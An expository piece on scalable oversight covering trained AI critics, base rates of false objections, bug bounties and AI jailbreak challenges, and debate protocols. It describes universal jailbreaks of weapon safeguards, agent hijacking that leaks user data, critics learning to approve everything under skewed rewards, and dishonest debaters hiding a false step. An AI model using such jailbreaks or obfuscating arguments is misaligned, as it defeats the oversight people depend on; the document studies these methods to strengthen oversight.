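Early work at OpenAI trained models to imitate critiques that people had written of short summaries (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). For one test, people wrote summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Other people then looked for flaws, either alone or with eight model-written critiques. They found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them.

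The model's help did not make people's critiques noticeably less accurate. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. But across all the summaries in the study, the largest increase was in the number of minor flaws people found, and most of the model's critiques pointed out something a summary had left out.

The models also seemed to recognise flaws that they did not put into words. Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model could tell that a summary was flawed with how well it could point out the flaw, and found a gap that did not clearly narrow in larger models.

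McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained OpenAI's later critic, CriticGPT, by having contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and explain each one. They asked the contractors to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and its scores served as the critic's reward. Raters agreed more when they had a known bug to look for, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

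CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But CriticGPT also invented more problems than people did. The more problems a critique lists, the more likely it is to include both the real bug and a false one. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable by sampling 28 critiques of the same code and choosing the one with the highest value of

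reward model's score + *b* × number of problems listed.

When *b* is raised, CriticGPT catches more bugs but also reports more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues do not know which value of *b* would be best for training other models. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and reported fewer that didn't exist.

The best evidence that CriticGPT found flaws others had missed comes from ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT objected to one of these, a second person reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of the reviewers who agreed with CriticGPT may have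 been wrong, since a confident critique can persuade a reviewer of a problem that isn't there.

### Rewarding a correct verdict

When tests can show whether work is correct, a developer can reward a critic solely for giving the right verdict. In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way, mainly to make them better at programming. Each model was given a programming problem with a proposed solution, and earned 1 if its verdict matched the test results and 0 otherwise. When these tasks made up 20% of the training data, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 47.2 on a set of coding benchmarks, compared with 45.7 after training only on writing code. When they made up all of the data, it averaged 44.5.

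These gains do not mean that the model became a useful reviewer. Ruan and colleagues had it write ten solutions to each problem, criticise each solution 64 times and submit the one with the most approvals. This did not improve its results.

The labels also penalise some correct objections. Ruan and colleagues counted a solution as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests, because slow tests sometimes time out on correct programs. A critic that notices a bug affecting one test in ten therefore earns 0 for objecting and 1 for approving. Other reviewers are also most likely to miss bugs like this, which show up on few inputs.

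In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) used a similar reward, +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, on full records of coding agents at work. They first trained a 30-billion-parameter model to imitate explanations written by GPT-5.5, then trained it with the reward on equal numbers of successful and failed records. The table shows the results on 43,445 other records, of which 34% were failures.

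| Model | Failures caught | Successes wrongly rejected | Objections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3% | 0.1% | 75% |
| After imitation | 62% | 33% | 49% |
| After the reward | 64% | 15% | 69% |

Training by imitation stopped the model from approving almost everything. Training with the reward then halved its false objections but hardly increased the number of failures it caught. Hu and Chong suggest that the failures it still misses may be more varied and have subtler signs, which would mean that it mostly catches the obvious ones.

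Neither reward depends on the critic's reasons. Hu and Chong's model produces an explanation for each verdict, but they have not yet examined whether these explanations are based on evidence. A judge deciding whether to believe an objection needs to know whether evidence supports it more than they need the verdict.

### Rewarding a better revision

A critic's comments should also help someone improve the work. In *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a model called the actor answers a mathematics question, the critic comments on the answer, and the actor revises it. The critic gets an indirect reward of 1 if the revised answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Xi and colleagues also tried subtracting the original answer's score, to reward improvement. For a given answer, that score is the same whatever the critic writes, so subtracting it cannot change which critique scores highest.

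Critics trained with either version became too conservative. They got better at leaving correct answers alone but barely improved at getting wrong ones fixed. Xi and colleagues think this is because the reward depends on the actor's answers and never directly on the critic's verdict. The critic learned to judge correct answers more accurately but got worse at judging wrong ones.

A simple calculation shows how an indirect reward can discourage correct objections. Suppose an objection leads the actor to fix a wrong answer 20% of the time and to spoil a correct answer 50% of the time, while approval leaves the answer unchanged. If the critic thinks the answer is wrong with probability *w*, objecting raises its expected reward only if

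0.2*w* > 0.5(1 − *w*),

which requires *w* to be above 71%. A critic that is 60% sure of an error does better by approving. The actor's ability to make repairs therefore affects whether the critic gains by speaking. If the actor can never fix a certain kind of flaw, the critic gains nothing by pointing it out.

Xi and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 when a wrong answer was corrected but only 0.2 when a correct answer stayed correct. In the example, this lowers the threshold to 33%. Critics trained this way became too aggressive. They got more wrong answers fixed but also caused more correct answers to be changed to wrong ones.

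Critique-RL instead trains the critic in two stages. In the first stage, the critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and nothing for its effect on the actor. In the second, it gets 1 for a correct revised answer plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model. The extra 0.2 lowers the threshold in the example only from 71% to 64%, so the method also relies on the first stage and the penalty to preserve good judgement.

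On a benchmark of competition mathematics, an actor with 3 billion parameters was right 36.9% of the time without a critic. Critics trained by two existing methods based on indirect rewards raised this to 44.5% and 46.1%, and Critique-RL raised it to 48.6%. Its critic's verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 65.1% and 69.3% for the other two. Skipping the first stage of Critique-RL lowered the actor's accuracy to 47.6%, and skipping the second lowered it to 45.9%. All the training used questions with known answers, although the critic does not need the answers afterwards.

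*ReCrit* (2026) handles the same problem by scoring four cases separately. It gives the largest reward for correcting a wrong answer and the largest penalty for changing a correct answer to a wrong one. Keeping a correct answer gets a small reward. Leaving a wrong answer wrong gets only a small penalty, because the model may be unable to fix it.

### Rewarding the exact fault

*RLAC* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with adversarial critic, has a critic name one specific fault in a model's work, such as a false claim in a biography or an input on which a program fails. An external validator then checks only that fault. If the fault is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the model gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

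The table compares what a critic earns under the three basic rules.

| What the critic does | Correct verdict | Correct revision | Exact fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a real flaw that the actor fixes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names a real flaw that the actor can't fix | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rejects flawed work for an invented reason | 1 | 0, unless the actor happens to fix it | 0 |
| Rejects sound work | 0 | 0 if the actor spoils it, otherwise 1 | 0 |

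If the validator is reliable, only the exact-fault rule always rewards the critic for reporting a real flaw and never for reporting an invented one. The critic also cannot approve, so an unproved approval can't compete with an objection the way it did in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments.

For eight-sentence biographies, the validator compared claims with Wikipedia. RLAC raised the share of correct claims from 65.3% to 88.9% for a model with 8 billion parameters. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% but needed 5.7 times as many checks. RLAC's advantage over that method came partly from making fewer claims. Its biographies averaged 3.03 false claims instead of 3.84, but also slightly fewer true ones (24.33 instead of 25.10). In code generation, RLAC had the highest average score of the methods compared, with 9% of the training data.

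RLAC rewards a critic equally for an obvious fault and for one that only it could find, so the critic does best by naming the fault it is surest of. Joint training partly counteracts this, because the critic has to look for subtler faults as the model it criticises learns to avoid obvious ones. But the critic never gains by reporting a fault that the validator can't recognise.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, give larger rewards for harder distinctions. Their critic writes a test for a bug in a software project. It gets no reward unless the test fails on the original code and passes on a known good repair. The reward is then 0.2, 0.5 or 1, depending on how well the test separates correct from incorrect repairs written by other agents. The critic gets the full reward only if the test accepts every correct repair and rejects every incorrect one, including those that are wrong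 in unusual ways.

Tests from an untrained critic lowered the share of bugs an agent repaired from 61.2%, its rate without outside tests, to 57.3%. Tests from the stronger GPT-5.6-sol raised it to 65.3%. After training, the critic wrote a test that failed on the original code and passed on the good repair for 62.2% of bugs, up from 22.2%. The trained critic's tests raised the success rate of a repair agent that Tao and colleagues had also trained from 68.3% to 72.6%.

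### Why most objections can be false when flaws are rare

Even if a critic does well on a balanced test set, most of its objections in practice can still be wrong. Suppose 5% of an AI system's outputs are flawed, and a critic catches 80% of the flawed outputs but also objects to 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, it would object to 40 of the 50 flawed ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so only 40 of its 135 objections, about 30%, would be right.

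In general, if a share *p* of outputs is flawed, and the critic objects to a share *t* of flawed outputs and *f* of sound ones, the share of its objections that are right is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table applies this formula to three critics. The second has the rates that Hu and Chong measured after the full training.

| Critic | 50% of work flawed | 5% flawed | 1% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
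| Catches 80%, wrongly rejects 10% | 89% | 30% | 7% |
| Catches 64%, wrongly rejects 15% | 81% | 19% | 4% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly rejects 1% | 99% | 81% | 45% |

When flaws are rare, making fewer false objections improves a critic's credibility much more than catching more flaws. At a 5% flaw rate, only 34% of the first critic's objections would be right even if it caught every flaw.

A judge who knows these rates and has no other evidence should think that any particular objection is probably wrong. If she upholds only objections that are more likely right than wrong, she dismisses all 135, including the 40 that identify real flaws. A reward based on her rulings then gives the critic nothing for finding those flaws. At least half of the objections would be right only if the critic wrongly rejected no more than about 4.2% of sound work.

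A second critic can make the first one's objection more or less credible. Suppose both critics have the rates in the example and make independent errors. If both object, there is a 77% chance that the work is flawed. If only one objects, the chance is only 9%, so a correct objection that the other critic doesn't share is even less credible than one from a critic working alone. If their verdicts instead have a correlation of 0.3 on flawed work and 0.3 on sound work, two objections mean only a 49% chance of a flaw.

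An objection that doesn't justify rejecting the work can still be a good reason to check it. In the example, a judge who investigates every objection finds a real flaw in about one of every 3.4 checks, compared with one in 20 if she picks outputs at random. Similarly, reviewers confirmed only about a quarter of CriticGPT's objections to "flawless" answers, but that was still four times the rate at which second reviewers found serious problems unaided.

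In the 2025 talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Maja Trębacz of OpenAI, who also worked on CriticGPT, says that GPT-5 finds more real problems when told to report every possible issue in a code change, but a smaller share of its reports are right. Telling it to report only serious bugs has the opposite effect. Trębacz says that OpenAI's trained reviewer checks all of the company's internal code changes, and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. Those reactions suggest that developers find the reviewer's objections useful, but they don't show how many flaws it misses.

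Rare flaws also distort the critic's training. If a correct verdict earns +1 and a wrong one −1, approving everything earns 0.90 on average when 5% of outputs are flawed. The critic in the example would earn only 0.79, so training could teach it to stop objecting. With equal numbers of flawed and sound outputs, as in Hu and Chong's training data, the critic would earn 0.70 and approving everything would earn 0. But as with planted flaws in spot checks, the critic then learns to object on weaker evidence.

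Another option is to measure accuracy on flawed and sound work separately. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) bases a critic's reward on the share of correct steps and the share of incorrect steps that it recognises. Tao and colleagues average two such shares when they score tests. With such an average, a critic that approves everything scores 50%, however rare flaws are. This keeps the critic looking for flaws, but the overseer still has to decide how much evidence an objection should require once the critic is in use.

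Training can also adjust how much a critic's opinion counts. In *ExecuCritic*, Cao and He (2026) train a programming model on test results plus a critic's scores. They multiply the critic's contribution by the correlation between its scores and the test results for the same group of programs. The critic therefore has a large influence when it ranks the programs as the tests do, and none when its scores are unrelated to the results. This raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 44.9% to 48.3%. But a critic that spots a bug the tests miss appears to be wrong, so it loses influence when its objection would be most useful.

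### When a critic removes correct objections

Developers can also use a critic to filter out false alarms, but its mistakes may then suppress correct objections. In *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (Melo, Duarte and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote rules that scan code for security vulnerabilities. A second model, acting as the critic, reviewed the resulting alarms without knowing which were real. When the critic doubted an alarm, the agent could narrow the rule so that the alarm disappeared or argue that the alarm was correct.

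Over eight runs on a benchmark of 1,230 small programs, the agent removed 665 alarms that the critic had doubted. According to the answer key, 568 of these were false, but 97 (15%) pointed to real vulnerabilities. Each alarm is in effect an objection to a piece of code, so the critic's doubts led the agent to withdraw 97 correct objections. The share of removals that were justified ranged from 68% to 100% across runs.

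Letting the agent contest the critic's doubts sometimes kept a correct alarm from being dismissed. In one case, the critic considered a login cookie safe because the program generated it from a long random number. The agent replied that Python's ordinary random number generator is predictable, and the critic changed its verdict. This protection depends on the agent arguing back, which it evidently did not do successfully in the 97 other cases.

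The filtering still did more good than harm by the researchers' measure, which gives equal weight to the share of alarms that are real and the share of vulnerabilities found. In every run, the agent's selective removals scored better than keeping or removing all the doubted alarms. Without the critic's feedback, however, the rules found 83% of vulnerabilities instead of 73%, while the share of alarms that were real fell from 78% to 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, as there were only eight runs with the critic and five without. An overseer who worries more about a missed vulnerability than about several false alarms might prefer the unfiltered version.

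The critic also looked for vulnerabilities that the rules had missed. It made 159 such reports, of which 61%, or about 97, were right, the same as the number of correct alarms removed. But 37% of the programs in this benchmark were vulnerable, so the critic's reports would probably be right much less often in ordinary software.

### Whether critics find what others miss

Studies of scientific reviewing give mixed evidence on whether AI critics notice flaws that people overlook. *PRISM* (2026) compared AI and human reviews against a pooled list of flaws. The AI system Reviewer2 found 64% of the critical flaws, while human reviews found 31%. At least 3.6% of the flaws Reviewer2 reported were invented, as were at least 16.2% of those reported by another AI system. These results suggest that AI critics can find many flaws that a single human review misses. But a pooled list leaves out any flaw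 that every reviewer missed, and it favours reviewers that raise many points.

As a stricter test, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) inserted 145 errors into papers and asked two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, to review them. Both caught only a small fraction. Adding one sentence telling them to verify the work roughly doubled the number they caught, so they had missed some errors because they weren't checking for them. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

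Newer models seem to look in places that people neglect, though not necessarily the important ones. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that the latest models draw most of their criticisms from a paper's appendix, which earlier models did not do. The models treat the paper as a single unit, while human reviewers give the main text and the appendix different weight. Such a critic may well raise points that nobody else does, but a judge who has to read many minor points could overlook a serious flaw among them.

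Adding more AI critics may bring fewer new objections than adding more people. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models and experts assessed the limitations of cancer research papers. The models tended to name the same limitations, while the experts named different, complementary ones. Each model's answer often combined points from several experts, so one AI critic may cover much of what a human panel would say, but a second may add little.

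*Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that the criticisms in different reviews of the same paper have overlapped more since language models became common. Overlap also rose between reviews that a detector did not flag as AI-written. The study does not establish that AI caused the change, and overall overlap was still low, at roughly 11% to 15% depending on which model grouped the criticisms.

The training rewards described above may contribute to this similarity, because most of them give the same reward for a flaw every critic would find as for one only a single critic has seen. McAleese and colleagues' planted bugs are a partial exception, since contractors chose bugs that an existing critic sometimes missed. Tao and colleagues' highest reward also requires a test to catch every incorrect repair, including the least obvious. Both methods use difficult examples with known answers, so they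 can train a critic to search harder without anyone having to decide, during training, whether a lone objector is right.

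## Bounties for red-teamers

An overseer can also invite outside red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a system fail. Many companies offer red-teamers a bounty, which is a payment for each flaw that the company confirms. Unlike a wage, a bounty doesn't reward time spent looking, and unlike output agreement, it doesn't reward matching the other reviewers. A red-teamer also earns nothing for merely arguing the other side, unlike an appointed devil's advocate. In the software example, if the company's check were reliable, an objector who is 90% sure of a flaw would have an expected payment of 90% of the bounty, even though eight of her peers had approved the work.

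A red-teamer who works for bounties earns nothing by approving, so she gives up nothing by objecting. In Bottman and Oblomkov's terms, the guaranteed reward *b* is zero, so it can make sense for her to report a flaw that she will probably fail to prove. But inventing a flaw also pays if it has any chance of being accepted, unless the company penalises false claims or writing the report takes too much work.

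### What the rules specify

A bounty programme has to define which flaws qualify and what evidence a finder must supply. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for harmful behaviour that isn't an ordinary security hole, such as when an attacker's text hijacks someone's AI agent and makes it leak that person's data. The hijacking must work in at least half of attempts. Anthropic pays nothing for an ordinary security report that lacks the detail needed to reproduce the flaw.

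Such rules keep out many invented flaws, but they also exclude some real ones. A report that an agent leaks data in one attempt out of ten would not qualify under OpenAI's rule, although a failure that common could harm many people if the agent had millions of users.

The rules also cover how payment depends on severity and who decides the amount. Google publishes a table of maximum payments based on the type of flaw and the importance of the affected system. According to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), Google's own reviewers then set the final amount, with bonuses or deductions for things like report quality.

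### When several people find the same flaw

Between 30% and 40% of bounty submissions are duplicates, according to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022). Usually, only the first person to report a flaw gets the bounty (*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, 2016). A company could instead split the bounty equally among everyone who finds the flaw. If each finder is equally likely to report first, they earn the same on average under either rule.

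Suppose *n* people search, and each independently finds a particular flaw with probability *p*. The company pays out if at least one of them finds it, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Each searcher's average payment is the bounty times this probability, divided by *n*. Dividing by *p* as well gives the average share for someone who has found the flaw:

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*) / (*np*).

The table shows the results for ten searchers and a bounty of 1.

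| Chance that each searcher finds the flaw | Average share for a finder | Average pay per searcher | Average pay if every finder got the full bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.100 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.065 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

A finder keeps most of the bounty for a flaw that others usually miss, whereas peer prediction penalises a reviewer for evidence that only she has seen. But before anyone starts searching, the obvious flaw is still the better target because a reviewer is much more likely to find it. Sharing the bounty only reduces its advantage over the 10% flaw from a factor of 9 to about 1.5. If all the flaws took the same effort to look for, the company would have to pay about 1.5 times as much for the 10% flaw as for the obvious one to make it equally attractive, and over ten times as much for the 1% flaw.

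Bounty hunters seem to prefer easy targets. *Observations From an Online Security Competition* reports that competition leads them to move quickly to new programmes, where they prioritise higher payouts and easier bugs. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) adds that the chance of finding another flaw falls quickly within a programme, so hunters have less incentive to search one company's software in depth.

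The formula also assumes that people find flaws independently. If all ten searchers relied on the same AI model and always found or missed the same flaws, each finder's share would be 0.1, however subtle the flaw. The reward for finding something unusual would then go mainly to people with different tools or methods.

If only the first person to report a flaw is paid, a red-teamer can spend weeks on it and earn nothing because someone else reported it a day earlier. This gives her a reason to send in a thin report quickly. Splitting the bounty equally among everyone who reports the flaw removes that incentive but encourages fake duplicates. If two people find a flaw and one reports it again under a second name, her share rises from a half to two thirds.

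### Paying more for harder flaws

Google's experience suggests that larger bounties can lead people to look for more valuable flaws. In July 2024, the company raised its maximum bounty for flaws in its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010, and left payments for the least important ones unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it.

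Flaws in the top tier increased by three a month. Reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, while the average payment for them went from about $5,100 to $13,000. Two other Google programmes, which had not changed their payments, saw no significant increase. The response was weaker for flaws that reviewers rated high or critical in severity, which rose by 55% although the average payment more than tripled.

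The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same. The additional high-value flaws came from existing participants who turned to harder targets and from a small group of very productive newcomers. Wang and colleagues can't rule out other causes of the increase. They also don't know whether the productive newcomers had previously worked on other companies' programmes. If they had, those companies may have lost some of the work that Google gained.

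### Bounties at AI laboratories

AI laboratories have used large bounties mostly to test the safeguards that stop models from helping people make biological, chemical and similar weapons. A jailbreak is a way of getting past such safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on many questions. Anthropic estimates that in one early test of a safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours across two months trying to find a universal jailbreak.

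Anthropic opened a demonstration version to the public in February 2025. HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programmes, reports the results in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Of 339 participants, four teams earned a total of $55,000. One team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline universal one, while the other two needed several different jailbreaks. The payments average about $162 per participant, but most people earned nothing. Later in 2025, Anthropic announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* that it would pay up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of an unreleased system. A single $25,000 prize would work out at about $8 an hour if the search took as long as the early test.

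OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. The first team to get all ten answers with several jailbreaks could earn $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) again offered $25,000 to the first winner, but for five questions. Under these terms, a second finder could receive only a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion, even if her jailbreak worked in a different way. The rule in effect treats separate flaws as duplicates, so it gives people little reason to keep searching after someone has won.

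In July 2026, OpenAI made the biology bounty an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. The announcement gives no results from the earlier rounds. The public Safety Bug Bounty paid much less at first, with two rewards averaging $500 in its first few days, according to the news site DIGIT.

These programmes mainly concern misuse and security. A reviewer who found that an AI system's research report was wrong probably could not claim a bounty, although scalable oversight depends most on people finding this kind of flaw.

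### The flood of false reports at curl

The software project curl, whose code transfers data over the internet in billions of devices, started a bounty in April 2019. It paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities before ending the bounty in January 2026. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, explained on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that the share of reports identifying real vulnerabilities had fallen from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% from 2025 onward, as the project received many false reports written by AI and the quality of other reports declined too.

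The payments help explain why people kept sending reports to curl. A confirmed report earned about $1,150 on average, so if 5% of reports are real, the average report is worth about $57 to its sender. That is good pay for a few minutes with a chatbot, though not for a day's work. Meanwhile, curl's volunteers had to read at least 20 reports to find a real one, up from six or seven.

Money was probably not the only cause. Figures from HackerOne, which hosted the bounty, showed no meaningful increase in reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails.

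What happened next is also hard to interpret. Reports declined at first, as Stenberg noted in an email on February 12, but curl had switched to a different reporting system at the same time. Curl returned to HackerOne in March without a bounty. By late April, according to Stenberg's post *High-Quality Chaos*, reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% were real vulnerabilities. Nearly all the reports involved AI.

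Ending the bounty may have discouraged some dishonest reporters, but AI tools had also improved, and people from many other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. The episode is therefore weak evidence that ending payments stops false reports. It is stronger evidence that people will report real flaws without a bounty, at least in software as prominent as curl.

The maintainers then struggled with the number of good reports, and stopped accepting any during July 2026. In November, an Anthropic scanning service sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong. So 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but most overstated its severity. A company that pays by severity has to spend time on claims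 like these even when nobody is inventing flaws.

### Deposits and reputation

One way to discourage careless reports is to require a deposit. Suppose a reporter earns *R* if the company confirms her claim and loses a deposit of *D* if it doesn't. Ignoring the effort of writing the report, she gains by submitting it only if the chance of confirmation exceeds

*D* / (*R* + *D*).

With *R* at $1,150, a $60 deposit sets this threshold at about 5%, and a $200 deposit sets it at about 15%. As with spot checks, however, a correct objector may keep quiet if she expects the company to miss her point.

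Stenberg considered charging a small fee for each report but decided against it. He expected international payments and refund disputes to create more work, and thought a fee would put off some people with real findings. Since curl never charged a fee, its experience can't show whether fees or deposits work.

Reputation systems favour reporters with a good record. HackerOne's system and its other settings were not enough to protect curl. One likely reason is that most of curl's reports come from people reporting to the project for the first time, many of them using pseudonyms. A strict reputation rule would also penalise a newcomer who has found a real flaw.

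### When the sponsor is the judge

A company that runs a bounty usually decides whether claims against its own products are valid. Confirming a flaw costs it money and may embarrass it. If hunters expect the company to reject half of valid claims, the bounty has to be twice as large to give them the same incentive to search. A company known for unfair rejections should attract fewer reports, but outsiders may not find out about the rejections. Participants in OpenAI's biology programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy makes sense when the findings could be dangerous, but it may make it harder for a rejected finder to get a second opinion.

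The company also chooses the scope, and can leave out findings it finds inconvenient. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, which the company handles in private programmes. The public bounty may pay for harmful flaws outside its listed categories if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", so a serious flaw that nobody knows how to fix could earn nothing.

A dispute between Stenberg and Microsoft, which did not involve a bounty, shows how much scope can matter. Stenberg reported that nuget.org, a Microsoft site for sharing software packages, was distributing severely outdated copies of curl. One dated from 2016 and had 64 known vulnerabilities. Microsoft closed the report within 48 hours because other people had made the packages and, in its view, were responsible for updating or removing them. A more reliable test of the flaws would not have helped Stenberg, because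 the disagreement was about who should fix them.

A published severity scale can limit a company's discretion. In 2026, Anthropic proposed a five-level scale for jailbreaks that could help cyberattackers. It adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can use it and how easily they can discover it. Reviewers may raise the resulting level but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that the jailbreak has no quick fix, which could disqualify a finding under OpenAI's rule. But if Anthropic's own staff assign the four scores, they can still underrate a jailbreak. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which could make it harder for one company to skew the standard in its own favour.

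Outside review offers stronger protection. curl can issue its own entries in CVE, the standard public catalogue of security flaws, but reporters can appeal if it refuses. Stenberg says the project can't simply dismiss minor vulnerabilities, because someone else would then issue the entries. Since October 26, 2026, curl has also handled less serious reports in public, where anyone can challenge its verdicts.

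An appeal of this kind decides whether a flaw enters the catalogue, but not whether the finder is paid. AI laboratories could apply the same idea to bounties by letting independent experts rule on appeals and re-examine a random sample of rejected claims. For dangerous findings, the experts could work under the same confidentiality rules as the red-teamers.

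## How debate rules protect a correct objector

A bounty can pay a lone finder well, but only if the company recognises the flaw. Debate gives the objector a way to lead a judge to it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both see the same question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the side that gave the most true and useful information. Only the judge's decision counts, unlike in the group discussions described earlier, which ended in a vote.

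### Why the headcount drops out

Suppose the overseer lets one of the two objectors in the software example debate the AI system that wrote the change. The winner gains 1 and the loser pays 1. If the objector gives the flaw a probability of *w*, and the judge finds for the correct side with probability *a*, her expected payment for objecting is

(2*w* − 1)(2*a* − 1).

With *w* at 0.9 and *a* at 0.8, this is 0.48. If she agrees with the AI system, there is nothing to dispute and each side expects 0. So she gains by objecting whenever she thinks a flaw is more likely than not and the judge does better than chance. The eight approvals don't appear in the formula. They could still matter if the judge knew about them and leaned toward the majority, so the overseer should probably keep the tally from the judge.

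Irving and colleagues add that exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments is enough to win, even if the opponent has given several. The objector therefore doesn't have to answer every argument in the software's favour. Both sides may also give the same answer, so nobody has to argue for something she believes is false, as a devil's advocate might.

Requiring the opponent to commit to an answer at the start helps the honest side. In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, the honest side won 89% of games when its opponent had to commit to one false answer, and 74% when the opponent could change its answer.

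The payment gives the objector only a modest reason to look for flaws. If 10% of changes are flawed and reading always reveals the flaw, reading adds 0.06 to her average payment with this judge. As with bounties, the overseer would have to raise the stakes enough to pay for a day's work.

### Narrowing the dispute to one step

A judge who can't follow a long calculation may still be able to check one step. Suppose an AI system adds up eight payments and reports a total of $295, but an objector says the total is $245. In each round, both sides give a total for each half of the disputed payments, and they continue with a half they disagree on.

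| Payments in dispute | AI system's figure | Objector's figure |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | $295 | $245 |
| Fifth to eighth | $185 | $135 |
| Fifth and sixth | $135 | $85 |
| Sixth | $75 | $25 |

The judge checks that each side's halves add up to its earlier figure, then looks at the sixth invoice. If that invoice is for $25, the objector wins, even if nine other reviewers had accepted $295. Eight payments take three rounds, 1,024 take ten, and a million take about twenty. Irving and colleagues use a similar procedure to settle how many primes are below a huge number. Their procedure ends with the judge testing whether a single number is prime.

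This is very useful when testing is scarce. Checking one random payment out of 1,024 would find a single error about 0.1% of the time, whereas one check at the end of a debate is enough to resolve the dispute.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read. One side writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and the other points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. If there are *s* operations, the judge needs to read at most

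log₂ *s* + 3

bits. The logarithm is for finding the disputed operation, and the other three bits are its result and two inputs. For about a million operations, this comes to 23 bits. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it measures what the judge saves but not what the objector has to spend.

### An honest side with limited resources

In the original debate proposal, the honest side might need an impossibly long computation to defend a true answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed rules that avoid this. One side writes out its whole argument, and the other either accepts it or points to one mistake. If human judgements are consistent, the honest side can always win with not much more effort than the task requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements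 doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

People often disagree, so the paper also covers uncertain judgements. In one example, an AI system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out a study because it thinks there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If its opponent disputes that estimate, human raters look at the study, and the AI system wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

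Settling such a dispute can take very many raters. The number depends on *K*, which measures how much the final answer's probability can change when the probabilities of individual judgements change slightly. When *K* is 1, the paper's formula gives about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, and this number grows with the square of *K*. It doesn't grow with the argument, but it can still be too large, although proofs often use much larger constants than practice would need.

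The rules save the judge time, but the objector still has to read the whole argument to find the mistake. The other side also has to write out every step in a form that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument written out this way can be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

### When nobody can find the false step

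The two sides can avoid writing everything out by splitting a claim into parts and arguing about one part at a time, as with the payments. But the objector then has to know which part is false. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest side can exploit this, based on debates between people. The dishonest side breaks an easy question into parts so that both sides know there is a mistake somewhere, but neither can find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

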